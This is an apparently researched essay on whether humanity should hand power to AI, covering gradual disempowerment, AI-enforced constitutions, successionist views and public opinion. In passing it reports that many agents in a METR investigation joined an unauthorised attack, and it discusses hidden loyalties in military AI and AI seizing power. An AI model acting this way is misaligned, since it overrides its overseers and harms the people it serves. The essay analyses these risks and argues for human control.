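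Critics also ask why people would lose control of machines that did what they were told. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that they would if developers solved alignment at little extra cost, because owners could have their AI systems warn them about any loss of influence and act to prevent it. Carlsmith's point that human values could compete through AI labour supports this objection. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, because each owner would still face pressure to give up control to keep up with the others.

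The objection is convincing for people who own a large share of the machines, but not very convincing for people who own nothing and whose government no longer needs them. If Greenblatt is right, a small group of human shareholders could end up ruling, and they would have few practical reasons to share their wealth with everyone else.

A slow loss of human influence might be harder to reverse than a dictatorship in one respect, because there would be no dictator to remove. A politician who wanted to bring humans back into the army and the courts would have to persuade people to accept worse services and a weaker defence, and might need other countries to bring humans back too.

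### Where AI societies might have more checks

A society of AI systems could be more divided than one made up of Stalin and his copies. Suppose that ten independent groups of AI systems have different values and each control a share of the computers, factories and weapons. If one group begins to oppress its members or its neighbours, the other nine can refuse to trade with it, shelter its dissidents or fight it. Its rulers may never die, but they still depend on others who can refuse to cooperate. Bad government would probably be easier to end in this society than under a single human with a wholly obedient AI workforce, because that human would not need the cooperation of anyone who could refuse.

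The ten groups would have to differ in substance. If they all ran on versions of the same model, they might share its blind spots and the same hidden loyalty. Identical training doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, since about 500 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents in METR's investigation stayed out of the unauthorised attack, but staying out of an attack is easier than stopping one. Humans would also gain little from the balance between the groups if all ten were content to leave them powerless.

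Bad government would at first be easier to end in a recognisably human future, because humans already die, disagree and disobey. This advantage would last only while governments needed people to work and fight for them. A human government that had automated its army and economy, and cured its leaders of old age, would have lost most of the checks that existing states have. A post-human society would have to create such checks deliberately, but it might be able to make them more reliable than human ones.

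### What might be worth making permanent?

AI that could keep a tyranny in power might also help prevent one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values. For example, an institution could use AI to guarantee that major decisions remained democratic, while leaving voters free to change everything else. Revolution could then be impossible, but people could still remove their leaders at the next election.

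MacAskill describes how a dominant power could enforce a constitution by training an AGI to uphold it and building military and police machines that obey it and take disputes to the AGI. The power would also store the original AGI, so that officials could reload it to check whether later systems had drifted. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant.

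The American constitution of 1787 prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Madison owned slaves. If courts could have consulted the founders' original opinions forever, and machines had enforced the answers, later generations might have found it much harder to decide that the founders were wrong.

A permanent guarantee is safer if it protects people's ability to change the rules than if it protects particular rules. But even a rule that requires free elections depends on judgements about who counts as a voter, and a constitution written today might be as wrong about digital minds as the American founders were about women and black people. Someone would therefore need the power to correct the guarantee, and they might abuse it.

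### Proposals for keeping options open

In January 2026 Forethought published two essays that bear on this problem. One, *Viatopia*, is named after MacAskill's term for a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to reach a very good future. Someone who aims for viatopia tries to keep catastrophic risks low and preserve many possible futures and moral views while people work out what they want, whereas a utopian has to say what the ideal society is.

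The other essay, *AGI and World Government*, which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. If so, the way a laboratory or a coalition of countries makes decisions already matters, because it could become the way the world is governed. A project that answered to several countries would at least begin with members who could object to one another. MacAskill also proposed an international convention to agree on rules for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI.

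Caplan's fears about world government apply to the convention as well as to the project. Keeping options open would require an authority that could stop anyone from closing them, for example by building a secret army or claiming distant stars, and that authority would be as open to abuse as any other singleton. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect better against totalitarianism than the present system. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but if it later became totalitarian, no free countries would be left to provide a way out.

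An expiry date for the authority could reduce this danger. If it had to dissolve every twenty years unless voters renewed it, and there was a 10 per cent chance each time that they would refuse, it would have about an even chance of ending within 130 years. But the vote would be useless if the authority counted the ballots and commanded the only army. Member states would together have to keep enough military and computing power to enforce a refusal and to check that the authority's machines would shut down.

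MacAskill presents the measures in *How to Make the Future Better* only as potential actions so far, and nobody has tested a temporary world authority or an AI that enforces a constitution. Governments could try less ambitious safeguards sooner, such as requiring outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties in military AI and making sure that no official or company has sole access to the most capable systems. Such rules would be much easier to pass while governments still needed human soldiers and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate if their leaders rejected the rules.

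## Who may decide that humanity should hand over or transform itself?

Most proposals for preventing lock-in try to preserve humans' ability to change course. Successionists think humans should one day give up that ability because better beings will be ready to take over. Even if successionists are right about those beings, somebody would have to put them in charge, and billions of people might object or hear of the plan too late.

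### What successionists want

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invite-only symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. A researcher from a major AI company said he could accept human extinction, because AI systems trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. A biologist preferred to merge humans with AI, but expected only a select group to make the transition, which means someone would have to choose who belonged to it.

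Vox calls the view highly influential, but a private meeting for people interested in an idea is a poor sample of an industry. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Teslo (2026) says she has overheard people call it acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but the view doesn't seem common to her.

Faggella defines a worthy successor as a post-human intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, control the government. His two criteria are consciousness and "autopoiesis", by which he means roughly the ability to sustain itself, evolve and generate new kinds of experience. Although his definition mentions government, neither criterion concerns how the successor would govern. An immortal dictator who deleted his critics could meet both. Some guests on his podcast, *The Trajectory*, picture something more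 political. The title of Joe Carlsmith's episode describes the successor as "A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization", which would need institutions.

The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful argument in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017), which runs roughly like this:

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a fairly low cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
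2. We will probably be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, including traits that give them better lives than ours.
3. Those creatures could use the planet's resources better than our descendants would.
4. So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller's criterion is how good the creatures' lives are. Their government matters only if it makes those lives better or worse, so a population designed to be blissful under a despot might meet this criterion.

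Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, argues that succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview he reasoned that no government or consensus directs humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will eventually gain resources and power. People can accept this forecast without welcoming the result, but Sutton welcomes it, partly because he thinks of AI systems as children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

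Parents leave the world to their children gradually. A daughter who turns eighteen gets one vote, and her parents keep theirs. If AI systems joined society on those terms, they would be fellow citizens and nobody would have handed over anything. Sutton comes closer than Faggella or Shiller to a political standard, since he thinks good societies depend on decentralised cooperation among agents with different goals. But he doesn't propose a way for people to refuse a handover.

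### Would a bad beginning spoil a good government?

Hume wrote in 1748 that almost all governments had begun in usurpation or conquest. William the Conqueror took England by force in 1066, and few people think English courts lack authority today because of it. If an AI takeover led to a thousand years of fair government among post-humans, those born later would not be to blame for the takeover. They would need courts as much as anyone, and it would be odd to say those courts had no right to try a thief.

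The injustice of a human conquest fades partly because the conquerors die. William the Conqueror died in 1087, but an AI that seized power might still be ruling ten thousand years later and enjoying what it took. The descendants of the conquered English also eventually chose their own parliaments. If the AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to accept the new order or receive compensation on the victims' behalf. Its government might treat its citizens very well, but its leaders would still be guilty of the worst crime in history.

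If humans survived, they might come to approve of their new rulers, but the rulers might have manufactured that approval. Agreement before the change, while people can still prevent it, is much better evidence that the change is acceptable.

### May humans take their own side?

According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. Bernard Williams had already answered this kind of charge in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study us and conclude that our part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. If some humans found this reasoning sound and offered to help, Williams thought the right question for them was "Which side are you on?"

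Williams thought there is no cosmic point of view from which humans matter more or less than anything else. In his view, humans value things from within human life and need no justification from outside it to defend themselves. A racist could also ask which side someone is on, but Williams argued that racists usually feel a need to back up their preference with claims about the other race, most of them false, whereas people accept "he's a human being" as a reason to help someone without any further claim. This difference would be less convincing in a society where digital minds lived alongside humans and could ask why that reason didn't apply to them.

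Partiality also has limits. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter's education instead of on a more gifted stranger's, but she may not poison the stranger to free up a university place. By the same reasoning, humans may refuse to give up power to better minds, but they may not enslave those minds to keep it. The argument shows only that humans needn't step aside as soon as someone else would govern better, not that humans are better at governing.

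In "Rescuing Conservatism", the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that a valuable thing that already exists deserves some loyalty as that particular thing. This reason for keeping it doesn't depend on whose side anyone is on. For example, the members of All Souls, his Oxford college, would have a reason to keep it even if someone could replace it with a slightly better institution. Cohen accepted that enough extra value could outweigh this reason. If humanity's value counted for 20 per cent more because it already exists, a successor worth 10 per cent more should not replace it, but one worth twice as much should. Successionists usually claim that a successor would be worth far more than twice as much.

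Cohen, a socialist, also didn't want to conserve injustice. His argument is therefore a better reason to preserve humanity and its ways of life than to preserve human government, much of which is unjust.

Pope Leo XIV goes further, writing of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human" in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Vox quotes. Vox objects that what counts as human has always changed, since even farming altered the shape of our jaws. The objection is fair if the Pope means to preserve a fixed list of human traits. But he also calls for regulation that can uphold justice and curb "the distorting effects of technological power", as quoted in the Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand of It*. An atheist who hoped to become post-human could agree with that demand, because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of human traits.

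Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tried to explain in a 2025 essay why successionist ideas spread. People who build advanced AI may believe both that their work is good and that it could end humanity, and it is uncomfortable to believe both. An idea that presents the end of humanity as an achievement relieves this discomfort, so it can spread whether or not it is true. Teslo quotes a good example of such an idea from the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

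This explains why people might believe in succession, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. One could explain the opposite belief the same way, because most humans would find it pleasant to think they deserve to stay in charge.

### Is the preference for human rule just habit?

In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse should say whether decreasing it would also make things worse. If she thinks it would, she should explain why the present amount is the best one. If she can't, she may just be attached to whatever exists.

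Hardly anyone thinks we would be better governed if voters and officials were less intelligent. Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, someone who also opposes making them slightly more intelligent should explain why. Bostrom and Ord allow several kinds of explanation, such as that evolution may have struck a balance we would upset, or that the change may be costly or risky. The appeal to evolution is weak here, since our ancestors didn't evolve to run countries of fifty million people. The test therefore supports modest, careful enhancement.

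The reversal test works less well against people who oppose a handover. Humans now make almost 100 per cent of final political decisions, and the figure can't go much higher. Someone who doesn't want to lower it prefers one end of the scale, just as people who want no slavery at all do. She isn't claiming that we happen to be at the best point in the middle.

A better check is to imagine that wise machines had always governed us well and someone proposed that humans take over. Colonial subjects faced a milder version of this choice. Manuel Quezon, who later became president of the Philippines, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans, because Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. He was arguing against the status quo, so we can't dismiss his view as a preference for it.

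Not everyone under outside rule agrees with Quezon. In 1967 the people of Gibraltar voted by 12,138 to 44 to stay under British sovereignty rather than join Spain. But they were choosing between two larger states, and they could vote on their future again, as they did in 2002. Their example suggests that people can reasonably accept distant rulers if they keep the power to reconsider.

### Changing one person at a time

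Humanity might also become post-human without a handover. Some people would buy memory implants, and others would choose genes for their children, until few recognisable humans were left. This looks like the most liberal route, because each adult consents to her own enhancement.

Free choices can produce a result that most people would have voted against. Suppose a town has 100 workers, and 34 of them are eager to get a brain implant. The other 66 would rather not, and each would count having one as a loss of 10 points. Enhanced workers win jobs and contracts from unenhanced ones, so each enhanced worker makes every unenhanced worker lose 0.3 points. Once the 34 have their implants, staying unenhanced means losing 10.2 points, so a reluctant worker does slightly better by getting one. Each new implant increases the loss for those still without one, until all 100 workers have implants. Nobody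 forced the 66 reluctant workers, but each is 10 points worse off than if no one had started.

With only 33 enthusiasts, anyone who refused would have lost 9.9 points, and everyone else would have stayed as they were. The law could also change the outcome by limiting the advantage of implants at work. If unenhanced workers lost only 0.1 points for each enhanced person, even the last of them would lose just 9.9 points, a small enough loss that they could still refuse.

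Political power can drift to AI in the same way, as companies and states delegate more to it to keep up with their rivals. In *The Silent Consensus*, published in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball describes a common but mostly unspoken expectation that human primacy will end this way, without anyone deciding that it should. Ball works at OpenAI but writes Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity.

The philosopher Susan Levin argues in *Posthuman Bliss?* (2021) that transhumanists' own reasoning undermines the free choice they promise. They distinguish themselves from twentieth-century eugenicists by leaving enhancement to individuals. But many of them also describe it as an enormous public benefit, and some regard unenhanced people as a danger to everyone. A government that believed this would have good reason to make enhancement compulsory. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe moral enhancements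 should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water".

Liberals can answer that thinking a choice is better doesn't commit anyone to enforcing it. Governments encourage exercise without requiring it. Savulescu himself thinks parents have a moral reason to select the child who can expect the best life, but that the law should generally leave the choice to them. On this view, the state may compel people only to prevent serious harm to others, as when it quarantines someone with a dangerous infection.

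This is a good answer for longer life or better memory, because someone who refuses these mostly affects herself. It works less well for moral enhancement, since Persson and Savulescu argue that unenhanced people might kill millions. A liberal who agrees with them about the danger could still ask for a less intrusive remedy. Governments can secure and inspect laboratories that handle deadly viruses, and they should try that before altering everyone's mind. If such measures failed, Levin would be right that the promise of free choice was hard to keep.

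### The quarrel over "handover"

AI companies quarrelled publicly in November 2026 over who should decide. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once machines drive more safely. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has often argued for human control. Much of the public criticism came from executives at competing companies, who gain if Anthropic looks bad.

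Amodei also replied himself, in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*. He called turning government over to AI a terrible idea. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions, he wrote, and even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. This is a proceduralist position. He treats driving a car or designing a drug as a separate matter, where AI may often do the whole job. The car example supports that distinction, because a passenger still chooses where to go.

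Others defend a handover openly. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if we built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. The people who had to be convinced might be only a few hundred engineers. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

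Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that Amodei brings democracy in too late, because a legitimate process for a technology this important would begin by deciding whether to build it at all. Governments have sometimes made such decisions in advance, although nobody held a referendum on the steam engine or the internet. Many countries ban human cloning, and in 2019 a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for editing the genes of embryos that became children. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative to a handover is worse or unstable. If he is right, the decision whether to build it may be the only one on which a vote could make much difference.

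### What does the public want?

A 2021 survey by Spain's IE University asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving their seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour, including 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were against. The survey was done before ChatGPT, when few people had talked with a capable AI. The proposal would also have kept some human legislators, who could presumably have taken the seats back, and someone tired of politicians could have supported it without wanting a machine to rule.

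Recent American polls give a very different impression, although they have asked more about control and safety than about AI legislators. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and 64 per cent think AI is developing too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

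CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. Still, anyone who wanted to hand over government to AI today could hardly claim that the American public had agreed.

Public opinion might change if AI cured several cancers, and people could then sincerely support a handover. Their support would count for more if they had tried the arrangement and could still end it. Average opinion would also hide disagreements. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that men are more positive about AI than women in every country in one recent survey, so a narrow majority for a handover might consist mostly of men.

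### Could any majority bind later generations?

An ordinary majority can let an AI run the tax office if the next parliament can take the job back. Democracies delegate power to central banks and courts on similar terms. No majority, however large, could justify killing the people who voted no. A peaceful handover that nobody could reverse, whether or not the new rulers treated people well, falls between these cases.

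John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person's freedom doesn't include selling himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. A people that voted for permanent rulers would give up its own freedom in a similar way, and other people's too. Rousseau had pointed out that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children. About 130 million children are born each year. If that continued for a thousand years under a permanent handover, the eight billion people alive at the time of the vote would be about 6 per cent of those who lived with the result.

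Requiring a large majority isn't much protection. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, more than the two thirds the constitution required. The police had arrested many of the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. The law was supposed to lapse after four years, but by then no opposition members were left to vote against renewing it.

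Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation could bind the next. In a letter to Madison in 1789, he used mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and he concluded that every constitution should expire after that long. Madison replied that later generations can fairly help pay for some decisions that benefit them, and that regular expiry would make government unstable. A successionist could use Madison's first point, because later generations might gain enormously from better rulers. But Americans could amend the constitution that Madison defended, while later generations could not undo a permanent handover.

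Refusing a handover also affects people who never voted on it, including patients who die of diseases that better rulers might have cured. But people can usually reverse a refusal the next year, which is a reason to require much more agreement for a permanent change than for a delay, unless the delay would make the change impossible later.

Shiller's proposal raises a special problem, because humanity could die out without any vote. If every couple freely decided not to have children, nobody's rights would be violated, and no later generation of humans would exist to complain. A government ban on having children, meant to make room for artificial creatures, would be different. Even if 90 per cent of the world's adults supported the ban, it would be imposed on more than 500 million who did not.

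A country that wanted AI rulers could require three referendums, held twenty years apart, and keep the power to dismiss those rulers in the meantime. Some voters in the last referendum would have been born after the first and grown up under AI rule. They could judge it from experience, though the government might also have shaped their opinion of it through their schools. Even three large majorities would only justify continuing the trial, because people born after the last vote would have had no say.
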